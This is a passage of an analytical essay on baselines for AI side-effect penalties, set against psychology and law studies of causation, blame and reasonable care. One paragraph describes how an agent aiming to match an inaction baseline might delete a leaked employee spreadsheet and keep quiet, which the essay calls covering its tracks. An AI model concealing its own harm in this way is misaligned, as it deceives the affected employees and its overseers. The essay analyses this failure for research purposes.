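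The Court of Appeal had reached the same verdict by treating Miller's conduct as one continuous act that began with the cigarette, which is closer to running the comparison from the beginning. Lord Diplock preferred to speak of a responsibility to act, partly because it was easier to explain to a jury. That reason concerns how trials are run, and the case is only indirect evidence of how ordinary people assign blame. Still, it is hard to believe that the rule would have seemed so natural if people generally thought that responsibility for an accident ended with the accident.

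### Which event people imagine going differently

In related work, psychologists have studied whether people trace an outcome to the latest event or to an earlier one. Much of this work concerns causes rather than blame.

Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, analyse an experiment by Thanawala and Erb (2024). Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. A scanner further along would block the package because it lacks the right label, and Brad turns the scanner on. Clara unplugs it, and the package arrives. Participants judged how far people in the story caused the package to arrive, and the experimenters varied the order of events:

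| Order of events | Whom participants rated as more of a cause |
|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | Clara |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | Clara |
| Brad, Clara, Anna | Anna |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | Anna |

In the first three rows, the woman who acted later gets more of the credit. The last row is an exception, because Anna acted before Clara and participants still rated Anna higher.

Quillien and colleagues explain all four rows by supposing that people imagine many versions of the story and see how closely the outcome goes along with each person's action. In each imagined version, an event stays as it was with probability s. Otherwise, whether it happens depends on how normal it is, which the model expresses as a probability p. An event that really happened therefore also happens in an imagined version with probability

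s + (1 − s)·p

The model fitted the ratings best when s was 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The estimate of p for Clara's action was 0.68. With these values, people would imagine her not unplugging the scanner in about 3% of versions if she acted first and about 27% if she acted last.

This also explains the last row. Brad acted last there, so people readily imagine that he never turned the scanner on, and in those versions what Clara did makes no difference.

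The main rival explanation is that people simply prefer to call recent events causes, without imagining anything. It gets the last row wrong, and its predictions correlate a little less well with the average ratings (0.81 compared with 0.88). But on a measure that allows for the models' complexity, the gap between the two was only about one and a half times its standard error, and the researchers fitted their model to existing data from a single story. The evidence for a recency effect is stronger than the evidence for this account of it, since several earlier studies found that people prefer to imagine changes to recent events. According to Quillien and colleagues, Henne and others argued in 2021 that this preference explains why people sometimes pick the latest event as the cause and sometimes the earliest.

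These results only partly favour the stepwise baseline as a description of how people think. People in the model change the latest event far more often than the first, but they sometimes change the first, whereas the stepwise baseline treats everything before the last step as fixed. People also change whichever event came last, even if somebody else was responsible for it.

A more important difference is what each comparison puts in place of the robot's action. The stepwise baseline replaces the robot's last action with doing nothing. When the owner thinks about the moment the robot drove past the running tap, she can just as easily imagine it closing the tap. Both comparisons start at the same moment, but in hers the floor is dry. How far back a comparison goes and what it substitutes for the actual conduct are separate choices, and designers who use the no-op at every step have combined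 them. None of these experiments included questions about blame, so they cannot establish which replacement people choose when they blame someone.

### How people want an agent to repair its own harm

Questions about repair have become practical with computer-use agents, language models that operate a computer with its mouse and keyboard. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people want such an agent to do after it has caused harm.

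The researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios and several repair plans for each. One example they wrote to guide the model describes an agent that retrained a system for screening job applications and then found that strong candidates were getting much lower scores. Twenty people with programming skills first compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers used these explanations to draw up eight qualities for rating a plan. Then 230 people, all American graduates who said they could program, rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these qualities and said which plan they would want if the harm had affected them.

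| Quality of the plan | Effect of one extra point (out of 5) on the odds of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Speed | 29% higher |
| Focus on the core problem | 28% higher |
| Comprehensiveness | 27% lower |
| Likelihood of success, long-term resolution, avoiding new harms, communication, respect for the user's choice | No reliable effect |

The percentages follow from the coefficients that Li and colleagues report. The researchers conclude that people favour quick, targeted repairs, even when those repairs are less thorough.

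The result for comprehensiveness applies to two plans that score the same on everything else, including speed and focus. Real plans are seldom like that, because a thorough plan usually takes longer and touches more of the system, so the result doesn't show that people want half the damage left in place. It is odd that likelihood of success had no effect, since few people would knowingly choose a plan that was going to fail. Perhaps most of the plans looked about equally workable.

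The raters also disagreed a good deal. Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally popular overall, this kappa would mean that two raters picked the same plan about 58% of the time. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference in values, but some of it could equally come from haste or confusion, and kappa alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

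The preferences followed enough of a pattern for a small model to learn from them. The researchers trained one and used it to choose among ten plans that an agent proposed. They tested this on 50 tasks in which an agent had to deal with harm on a real desktop system. From people's comparisons of the results, they estimated that people would prefer this agent to the same agent without the extra model 67% of the time.

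Every participant in the main study chose between two repairs. They couldn't choose to leave the harm unrepaired, and they didn't rate how much blame the agent deserved. The study therefore assumes that an agent should repair what it has damaged, and it doesn't measure how much worse people think of one that doesn't. A direct test would be to describe versions A and C of the kitchen to different people and ask them how much they blame the robot for driving past the tap.

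The preference for focused repairs fits one aim of an impact penalty, which is to change no more than necessary. But an agent that only wanted to get back to the inaction baseline might repair things in a way that people dislike. In one of the desktop tasks, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. If it had done nothing, nobody would have seen the file or received an apology. Deleting the message and keeping quiet would therefore bring the world closer to the baseline than deleting it and telling people what had happened. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as an agent covering up its tracks, and an agent that quietly deleted the message would literally be doing that.

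In Li and colleagues' example, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. Communication had no reliable effect on people's choices overall, but it mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and who gets access to a system. Employees whose details had been in a public channel would presumably want to be told.

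## Comparison with the normal course of events

When an agent leaks a file and keeps quiet about it, people may compare its silence with what a colleague would normally do after such a mistake. The owner of the flooded kitchen could be making the same comparison. If household robots normally close running taps, she will easily imagine hers closing this one. If they normally fetch parcels and ignore everything else, she may not think of the tap as part of the robot's job. On this view, people compare an outcome with the normal course of events, and they seem to compare it with inaction only because inaction is usually normal.

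Most of the evidence is about what people call a cause rather than whom they blame. It is still relevant because many psychologists think that how much people blame someone depends partly on how far she caused the harm.

### From dead flowers to norm theory

The idea draws heavily on *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, yet people say that the match caused it. Hart and Honoré argued that this is because people pick out as causes the conditions that depart from the normal course of things, and treat the rest as background.

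They applied this comparison to omissions too. If flowers die for lack of water, people say the gardener's failure to water them was the cause. The neighbours didn't water them either, but neighbours normally leave other people's flowers alone, while the gardener had a duty to water them and usually did. An inaction baseline cannot distinguish the gardener from the neighbours, because all of them did nothing.

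Hart and Honoré also saw that what counts as normal depends on who is looking for the cause. A peasant may say that a drought caused a famine, while an international food agency, which expects droughts, may say that the government caused it by not storing grain.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller developed a related idea, called norm theory, in 1986. An event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come easily to mind, and people react more strongly to abnormal events. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes one of the original experiments. Two people have accidents while driving home from work, one on his usual route and the other on a new route that he took for a change of scenery. Most participants thought that the driver on the new route would feel worse, presumably because it is easy to imagine him taking his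 usual route.

Norm theory also explains why people expect an investor to regret a bad switch more than a bad decision to stay put. People find it easier to imagine undoing an action than taking one that nobody took. But as Feldman and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Miller assumed that inaction was the more normal choice without explaining why.

In 2009 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe brought the legal and psychological ideas together. They argued that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that norms determine which alternatives seem worth imagining. They thought this habit was useful because it draws attention to things that somebody could sensibly change. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock formalized the idea by ranking possible worlds according to how normal they are. An event counts as a cause only if the alternative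 in which the outcome changes is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world in which the gardener waters the flowers meets this condition, but one in which a neighbour climbs the fence to water them does not.

### What usually happens and what ought to happen

"Normal" can refer to a descriptive norm (what usually happens) or a prescriptive norm (what ought to happen). *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives an example of each. A sunny winter in Oregon would break a descriptive norm, though nobody would have done anything wrong. Police officers who ignore a suspect's rights break a prescriptive norm, even where officers usually do so.

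The standard test is a story that Knobe and Fraser published in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite her reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pen.

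Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. Both groups usually take pens, so how often they do it can't explain this. In a later study, Phillips and colleagues changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, and participants were less inclined to call the professor the cause.

Roxborough and Cumby (2009) tested a version in which the two kinds of norm conflict. Professors always took pens although the rules forbade it, and assistants never did although the rules allowed it, so the assistant who took a pen was doing something very unusual. On the whole, participants still said that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

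Icard and colleagues treat normality as a single quantity that combines statistical and prescriptive norms, but they don't specify how the two combine. This is a reasonable simplification in psychology, since both kinds of norm seem to shift causal judgments in the same direction. It is more of a problem for designers, who can record what usually happens but can't infer from those records what ought to happen.

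### A formula for normality

Icard and colleagues turned the idea into a measure of causal strength. Suppose that an event C and another event A came before some outcome. A person who wonders whether C was a cause imagines the situation many times over, and C happens in a share P(C) of the imagined versions. The more normal C is, the larger this share. What she checks depends on the version:

- If C is absent, she checks whether the outcome would have failed to happen, with A as it was. The result, N, measures how necessary C was.
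- If C is present, she lets A vary and checks whether the outcome would still have happened. The result, S, measures how far C was sufficient.

The strength of C as a cause is the average of the two, weighted by how often she imagines each kind of version:

κ = (1 − P(C))·N + P(C)·S

In the pen story, the receptionist runs out only if both people take a pen. Without the professor's pen there would have been no shortage, so N is 1. With it, there is a shortage only if the assistant takes one as well, so S is P(A). Suppose, purely for illustration, that people imagine a permitted act in half of the versions and a forbidden act in a tenth of them:

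| Rule | Strength of the professor's act | Strength of the assistant's act |
|---|---|---|
| Only assistants may take pens | 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.55 |
| Both may take pens | 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.75 |

When the professor breaks a rule, his score goes up and the assistant's goes down, although she behaves identically in both rows. Kominsky and colleagues had already found an effect like the one on the assistant's score in a story about a board game, where the player wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice total high enough. Participants gave the coin less credit when the player needed more than 11 on the dice than when he needed more than 2.

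The formula gives the opposite result when either event would have been enough for the outcome. N is then 0, because the outcome would have happened without C, and S is 1. That leaves κ = P(C), so an event that breaks a norm should seem less of a cause than one that keeps it. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this prediction, and they tested it. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. The detector needs two people in one version and only one in another. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused it to go off. The averages across all the stories were:

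| Type of norm | Both events needed, norm broken | Both events needed, norm kept | Either event enough, norm broken | Either event enough, norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (426 participants) | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Descriptive (370 participants) | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal is smaller than the ordinary effect, but it appears for both kinds of norm.

The formula also implies that breaking a norm should matter more when the other event is abnormal too. In the pen example, forbidding the professor's act raises his score by 0.20, but would raise it by 0.36, from 0.55 to 0.91, if the assistant's act were already forbidden. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) reported robust evidence for this kind of interaction from a study of moral norms with 1,000 participants and a study of malfunctioning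 objects with 3,000.

The exact equation may still be wrong, because researchers have better evidence that normality affects causal judgments than for any particular account of how it does. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, think that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what actually happened, and then judge how strongly the event and the outcome go together across them. The model of Anna, Brad and Clara's conveyor belt uses this approach. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues gave 47 students a harder problem about hormones in mice, with several steps and effects that were only probable. None of the models they compared could predict the full range of the students' answers.

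### Ned's motorboat

If normality explains why people treat acts and omissions differently, the difference should reverse in the same circumstances as the effect of normality does. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*. They began with two explanations of why people usually rate actions as more causal than inactions.

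The physical explanation is that someone who clicks a mouse or turns a key transfers force to the world, while someone who does nothing doesn't. The counterfactual explanation is that people find it easier to imagine an action not happening than to imagine an action in place of an inaction, so they notice more often when an outcome depended on an action than when it depended on an inaction.

In one of the stories, Ned's motorboat starts when he turns the key if the motor is in the lock position. Depending on the version, he either finds the motor in the wrong position and moves it, or finds it in the right position and leaves it. The boat starts in both cases. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the boat started because Ned changed the motor's position, or because he did not change it. Two other stories involved a guitar and a dryer, and each of the 806 participants read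 one version of one story.

The average rating was 6.25 for actions and 5.75 for inactions. The difference was statistically reliable, but both averages were far above the neutral point of 4, so participants thought that inaction could also be a cause.

Henne and colleagues then changed the stories so that either of two conditions was enough. Ned's boat now starts if the motor is in the lock position or if the gear is in neutral. The gear is already in neutral. Another 806 participants read these versions. A final experiment, with 1,695 participants, used new stories that always mentioned two possible causes.

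| Stories | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| One condition mentioned | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Either of two conditions enough | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| New stories, both conditions needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| New stories, either condition enough | 3.26 | 4.50 |

Force cannot easily explain the reversal. Ned pushes the motor into position just as hard whether or not the gear is in neutral, and he doesn't push at all when he leaves the motor alone. If people rated actions higher because actions transfer force, they should have kept rating them higher.

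The counterfactual account predicts the reversal. Suppose that people who read that Ned moved the motor imagine him moving it 40% of the time, that people who read that he left it alone imagine him leaving it alone 70% of the time, and that both groups imagine the other condition holding half the time. When both conditions are needed, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.80 for the action and 0.3 + 0.7·0.5 = 0.65 for the inaction. When either is enough, it gives 0.40 for the action and 0.70 for the inaction. These percentages are invented, but any pair in which people imagine the inaction more often would produce the same reversal.

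The order of events may account for some of the reversal. When Ned moves the motor in the reversed version, the boat is already going to start, so participants may have thought that he was adding something pointless. When he leaves the motor alone, both conditions are in place before he looks.

The other reason is that Henne and colleagues tried and failed to measure the thinking their account describes. They asked people how relevant the alternatives were. Early results looked promising, but in a replication people rated the alternatives to actions no more relevant than the alternatives to inactions. People might favour some alternatives without being aware of it, but that would make the account harder to test.

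More recent evidence against the force account comes from O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*. In a crowded bar, Mike accidentally knocks a bottle. Jack reaches out to catch it, Peter pushes Jack, and the bottle falls and spills. The researchers varied only how easily Jack could have caught it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 626 participants' average agreement that each man had caused the spill was:

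| Jack's chances | Mike, who knocked the bottle | Peter, who pushed Jack |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled juggler, with the bottle in easy reach | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Slow, with the bottle hard to reach | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Jack never touches the bottle in either version, so he transfers no force to it. The versions differ in how normal it would have been for him to save it. The effect was less clear in a second experiment with about 2,000 people and five new stories. In four of the stories, participants rated the person who blocked the rescue above the original cause when the rescue would have been normal. But the results for abnormal rescues varied a great deal from story to story.

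### Whether people blame first

The social psychologist Mark Alicke explains the influence of norms differently. He thinks people want to blame whoever behaved badly, and that this desire leads them to overrate how much that person caused the harm. In his best-known experiment, published in 1992, a driver who is speeding home has an accident. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Participants saw the driver as more of a cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine, although what he meant to hide had no effect on the collision.

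If Alicke is right, causal judgments are poor evidence of the comparison people make when they assign blame, because people may assign blame before they judge the cause.

The reversals are hard for him to explain. Billy behaves worse when he enters the room without permission than when he has it. Yet if one person is enough to set off the detector, participants call Billy less of a cause when he lacks permission. A wish to blame him should have led them to call him more of a cause.

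Norms also affect causal judgments when nothing has gone wrong yet and there is nobody to blame. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) showed 275 people videos of two balls colliding near a paddle. They told participants beforehand either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. Each video stopped before one of the balls reached a goal, and participants chose what would cause it to get there. In all three videos, they were more likely to choose an event if it broke the rule, though the effect was much weaker in one.

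These experiments show that blame can't be the whole explanation, but it may still play a part. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a norm raised causal ratings by less in one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit. A flooded kitchen has a plausible culprit and a real loss, so the owner's view of what caused the flood could well reflect both what she thinks is normal and how annoyed she is.

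### When acting is the normal thing to do

If people use inaction as a baseline only because it is normal, omissions should lose their advantage when people expect action. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) found that after a heavy defeat, people consider it more normal for a football coach to change the team than to leave it alone. People usually expect more regret after action than after inaction, but if the next match also goes badly, this difference shrinks or even reverses, so that the coach who changed nothing may seem likely to feel worse. After a win, leaving the team alone is the more normal choice.

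Goalkeepers are a more famous but weaker example. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. A goalkeeper must choose what to do before he can clearly see where the ball is going.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Number of kicks | Share of kicks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Jumped left | 141 | 14.2% |
| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 33.3% |
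| Jumped right | 127 | 12.6% |

Bar-Eli and colleagues conclude that goalkeepers jump too often. They attribute this to the norm of jumping, which makes a goalkeeper feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping the wrong way.

They also surveyed 32 of the top goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 ranked jumping as more normal than staying in the centre. Seventeen said they would feel equally bad about conceding a goal whether they jumped left, jumped right or stayed in the centre, and 15 of those gave the worst possible rating. Of the remaining 15 goalkeepers, 11 would feel worse after staying in the centre and four would feel worse after jumping, a split that could fairly easily be due to chance.

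Researchers also dispute whether staying put is the better choice. The 33.3% comes from six saves in 18 attempts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 59%. *Should I stay or should I go?*, which adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, rejects the conclusions of Bar-Eli and colleagues outright. *Gender differences in soccer penalty shootouts* points out that the people who coded the kicks in such studies decided for themselves how wide the centre of the goal was, which affects how often a goalkeeper would have done well to stay there. The penalties do show that standing still can be the unusual choice, but they are much weaker evidence about whom the fans blame.

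Roles with duties bear more directly on blame. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron reported in 1996 that people distinguished less between harmful acts and harmful omissions when the person being judged had a role that made her responsible for the victim. Hart and Honoré's gardener example would lead one to expect this pattern.

In 2016, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter argued that earlier studies had compared acts and omissions that broke different rules. For example, John breaks a strict rule against harming people when he recommends the dressing that will make Ivan ill, but a vaguer rule about warning people when he says nothing. When Willemsen and Reuter wrote stories in which the act and the omission broke equivalent rules, the difference in moral judgment disappeared. If this holds generally, a good part of omission bias arises because most rules forbid actions rather than require them.

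It is harder to say whether inaction serves as a baseline in its own right. Nobody has a duty to move a motor into the lock position or to leave it there, yet participants still rated Ned's action as more of a cause. One could explain this by saying that leaving things alone is generally normal, but researchers would have to measure normality separately, as Bar-Eli and colleagues did when they asked goalkeepers about it. If researchers instead call inaction normal whenever people judge omissions leniently, and abnormal whenever they don't, no result could count against the theory.

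Feldman and colleagues distinguish what a person has done in the past, what the situation leads others to expect, and what people in the society generally do. Each affects regret separately, and the effects add up. A robot that has closed the tap every previous afternoon might therefore surprise its owner by driving past it, even if no other robot has ever touched a tap.

### A default policy as the baseline

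The closest equivalent in an impact measure is a default policy, a rule for what the agent would ordinarily do. The baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had followed it:

s′ₜ = sₜ(π₀)

Here π₀ is the default policy, and sₜ(π₀) is the state at time t if the agent had followed π₀ from the start. The inaction baseline is the special case in which π₀ takes the no-op at every step. A stepwise version replaces only the agent's last action with the one π₀ would have taken.

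In a predictable world, an agent that follows its default policy never receives a penalty, just as an idle agent never receives one under the inaction baseline. Because the designer now measures impact against the default policy instead of inaction, that policy needs to be safe.

For the car on the highway, following the road is a much better default than doing nothing. But "follow the road" doesn't specify how fast to go, which way to turn at a fork, or what to do when a child runs into the road. As the designer adds these details, the default turns into a complete driving program. If she already had a program that drove safely in every situation, she would have much less need for an impact penalty.

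She could instead learn the default from recordings of human drivers, but averaging their behaviour can give absurd results. If half the drivers steer left around a fallen branch and half steer right, the average driver drives straight into it. She can avoid this by picking one typical driver at random, but then a car that sensibly steers left gets a penalty whenever the random driver went right. Recordings also help least in rare situations, where a penalty for side effects may matter most.

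The designer also has to decide whose behaviour sets the default. The gardener and his neighbour have different defaults for the same flowers, because only the gardener normally waters them. A parcel robot's default might be based on what other parcel robots do, what housekeepers do, or what the courier did when he used to bring parcels into the kitchen.

Some existing methods use a default policy without calling it one. In the experiments on overseeing language-model agents, the software agent's baseline was the fix it had spent the least effort on. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from the one they started with. The starting model works as a default, but the penalty compares how likely the two models are to produce each piece of text, not the states of the world that follow. An ordinary command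 therefore gets almost no penalty, even if on this occasion it deletes somebody's files.

### Two taps and three defaults

In the kitchen example, the result depends almost entirely on which default the designer chooses. The reward, β and the deviation measure are the same as before. In version A the owner has forgotten to turn off the tap and gone out, and in version B she is at home, filling the sink.

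| Default policy | A: only fetches the parcel | A: also closes the tap | B: only fetches the parcel | B: also closes the tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave taps alone | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Close every running tap | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Close a running tap if nobody is at home | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The totals in the first row match those under the inaction baseline, and the totals in the second row match those under the starting-state baseline. Only the third default leads the robot to save the floor in version A and leave the owner's water alone in version B.

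This is an improvement, but it requires the designer to think of taps. If she can write a rule about closing taps in empty houses, she could instead reward the robot for following it. The rule will also fail sometimes, for example when the owner is upstairs and has forgotten the tap, or when the owner has gone out to the garden for two minutes while the sink fills.

A designer who doesn't want to pick a single default could copy the idea of imagining many versions. Suppose similar robots close the tap in version A in a share q of cases. The expected deviation is then 2q for a robot that drives past and 2(1 − q) for one that closes it. With q at 0.4, driving past gives 10 − 2·0.8 = 8.4, and closing the tap gives 10 − 2·1.2 = 7.6. The robot therefore scores higher by doing what more than half of similar robots do, so it will let the kitchen flood if 60% of them do.

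People's judgments probably depend on normality in a different way. In version A the flood needed both the owner's forgetfulness and the robot's failure to stop, so the formula for two necessary events applies. Suppose people imagine the owner forgetting the tap in a tenth of the versions they consider. If robots normally ignore taps, and people imagine the robot driving past in nine tenths of versions, the robot's causal strength is 0.1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19. If people expect robots to close taps, and imagine it driving past in only a tenth, its causal strength is 0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.91, and the owner's falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The inputs are invented, but these predictions suggest that what a manufacturer leads its customers to expect of a robot could have a large effect on how they judge it for the same flood.

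### Harmful customs

A baseline of normal behaviour treats harmful behaviour as harmless whenever everybody does it. Suppose the staff of a workshop have always poured used solvent down a drain that leads to the river, and a cleaning robot takes over the job with a default learned from them. The robot receives no penalty for pouring the solvent away. If the measure counts all changes, it is penalised for taking the solvent to a disposal site, because the river ends up cleaner than usual. The inaction baseline does better here because it counts pouring the solvent away as a change. If the robot had done nothing, the solvent would have stayed in its bucket.

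The objection is more damaging to the machine baseline than to the psychological theory, because people don't judge only by custom. In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, professors always took pens, and participants still held the professor responsible for the shortage. Similarly, if a robot drives past a running tap and the kitchen floods, the owner is unlikely to be satisfied with the manufacturer's explanation that all its robots do this.

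The pen story, however, includes an explicit rule and several reminders. When a custom is old enough, people may no longer see anything wrong with it, and then it would not count as abnormal under either kind of norm. Hart and Honoré thought that custom often determines what people regard as normal. The food agency blames the government for the famine only because it has come to expect governments to store grain.

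A designer could instead base the default on what the robot ought to do. This would handle the solvent case, but she would have to specify much of what an impact penalty was supposed to let her leave out. The baseline would also become a standard of conduct rather than a neutral reference point, which would change the purpose of the penalty.

Even a good rule may not be enough to calculate a penalty. A rule against pouring solvent down the drain excludes that action but leaves many others. The robot might have stored the solvent in a sealed can, spilled some on the way to the disposal site, or left it by the door for somebody else. To compare the actual workshop with the one that should have existed, the designer has to decide which of these the robot would have done, and how well.

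## Comparison with what a competent person would have done

When we imagine what would have happened if somebody had acted, we have to specify how she would have acted, because she might have done it well or badly. A robot has many more ways to try to close a tap than to stand still, and some of those attempts would break the handle.

*Marbles in Inaction* (Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, 2017) illustrates the underspecification problem with the example of Billy, who is driving along a lonely road when he sees a crashed car with an unconscious man at the wheel. Billy drives on, and the man dies because nobody gave him medical help. Many people would say that Billy's failure to stop contributed to the death, which assumes that he would have known what to do. A nervous Billy might have stopped and still failed to save the man.

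They suggest that people use their expectations to imagine many ways the missing action could have gone, and that the more often the outcome changes in these imagined versions, the more the omission seems to have caused it. To test this, they showed 476 people an animation in which ball B rolls either through a small gate or past it, while ball A stays still. Participants agreed more that B went through because A didn't hit it than that B missed because A didn't hit it. A collision would have been more likely to knock B off a path through the gate than to send it through when it was going to miss.

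Ratings were higher when participants had some idea of how marble A would have moved. Some read that it belonged to Andy, who wanted either to help or to hinder the other player. In the researchers' model, the imagined Andy chooses the best possible shot but aims it slightly wrong, much like a competent player.

In a second experiment, a wall could move in only one way, and moving it would certainly have changed where the ball went. The average rating was 87.5 out of 100 when the ball went through the gate and 89.0 when it missed. Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, likewise found that people call an omission more of a cause when they are surer that acting would have changed the result.

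These participants judged what caused a ball to roll where it did, not whether anyone was to blame. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether somebody must pay for a harm.

### The reasonable person

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The injured person has to show, among other things, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same situation, and that proper care would have prevented the harm.

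*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows why it matters how good the missing action would have been. Three night watchmen went to a hospital after drinking tea that made them vomit. The doctor on duty did not examine them and, through a nurse, told them to go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the doctor should have examined him, but that even proper treatment would have come too late, so the hospital did not have to pay.

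The judge assumed that the missing treatment would have been competent, neither miraculous nor poor. This is the competent-person standard, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if a reasonably skilled and careful person had acted in the agent's place. It specifies both the missing action and how well that person would have done it.

The standard stays the same even if the defendant is less capable. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she was doing her best. Following custom does not always meet the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply radios either. The court still held the owners liable, because it thought that a whole trade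 could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, the fact that the workshop's staff have always poured solvent down the drain would not excuse them.

Learned Hand, who wrote that judgment, later suggested a formula for when leaving out a precaution is negligent:

B < P·L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a running tap in an empty kitchen has a one in ten chance of causing a flood that would cost £2,000, so P·L is £200. Closing the tap takes a few seconds and at worst annoys an owner who wanted the water, so a careful helper would close it or ask her.

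*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) describes a long dispute between scholars who define reasonable care by costs and benefits and others who ground it in a community's customs or norms. The dispute has mostly been philosophical, even though ordinary jurors often decide whether somebody behaved reasonably.

### Average, ideal or something between

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether people understand "reasonable" as what is common, what is good, or a mixture of the two. In the first experiment, 48 people estimated the reasonable amount of each of 20 things, such as the number of calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts, taken from an earlier study. For 17 of the 20, the mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal.

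The average and the ideal together explained 98% of the variation in the reasonable amounts. The average alone explained 88%, and the ideal alone 87%. In a second experiment, 59 people answered as if they were jurors, and again both the average and the ideal helped predict their answers.

A third experiment used quantities that courts might have to judge. Participants estimated that the average delay before a criminal trial was 17 weeks, the ideal delay 7 weeks and the reasonable delay 10 weeks. For the time allowed to return a product, they put the average at 4 weeks, the ideal at 6 and the reasonable time at 5.

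These are group averages, so they don't prove that any one person has a mixed idea of what is reasonable. If 30% of participants had answered with the average delay and 70% with the ideal one, the mean would also have been 10 weeks. Most of the first twenty items also had little to do with protecting other people from harm. A person could accept a fairly ordinary number of calories as reasonable and still expect a surgeon to take much more care than is ordinary.

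Later work mostly supports a standard between the average and the ideal. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence counts against the idea that people do an intuitive cost-benefit analysis or apply a demanding moral test. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026), in *How to make a reasonable person*, review the same field and agree that people's idea of reasonableness seems to combine the average and the ideal, though they cite Baumgartner and Kneer as dissenting. Wu and colleagues also mention evidence that knowing the outcome affects what people call reasonable. If so, the owner who finds a flooded kitchen may hold the robot to a higher standard than she would have before the flood.

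An intermediate standard fits the solvent case quite well. It expects more of the staff than the common practice of pouring solvent away, but less than everything a perfect workshop would do.

### What people expect of a particular person

The reasonable person is a general standard, but people also judge a person against what they expected of her in particular. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) model responsibility as depending on what an action reveals about the person and how close the action came to deciding the outcome. The model closely matched participants' judgments in three experiments.

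It also offers an answer to an old puzzle about whether surprising actions earn more or less credit. They earn more if they suggest the person will do well in future, and less if they suggest the person will do badly. For example, a goalkeeper who stops a shot that few others would reach has probably shown skill, while a gambler who wins on a foolish bet has shown poor judgment.

When people assign blame, they also consider what somebody was able to do. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, showed 21 people two penalty kicks in which the goalkeeper dived the wrong way. If he had dived the right way, he could have saved one shot but not the other, which was too close to the post. Fourteen people blamed him more for the shot he could have saved, and the other seven blamed him equally for both.

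This is a small study, but it fits the hospital case. The goalkeeper made the same mistake both times, as far as anyone could tell from his dive. The situations differed in whether a better choice would have stopped the ball.

### Replacing a carpenter

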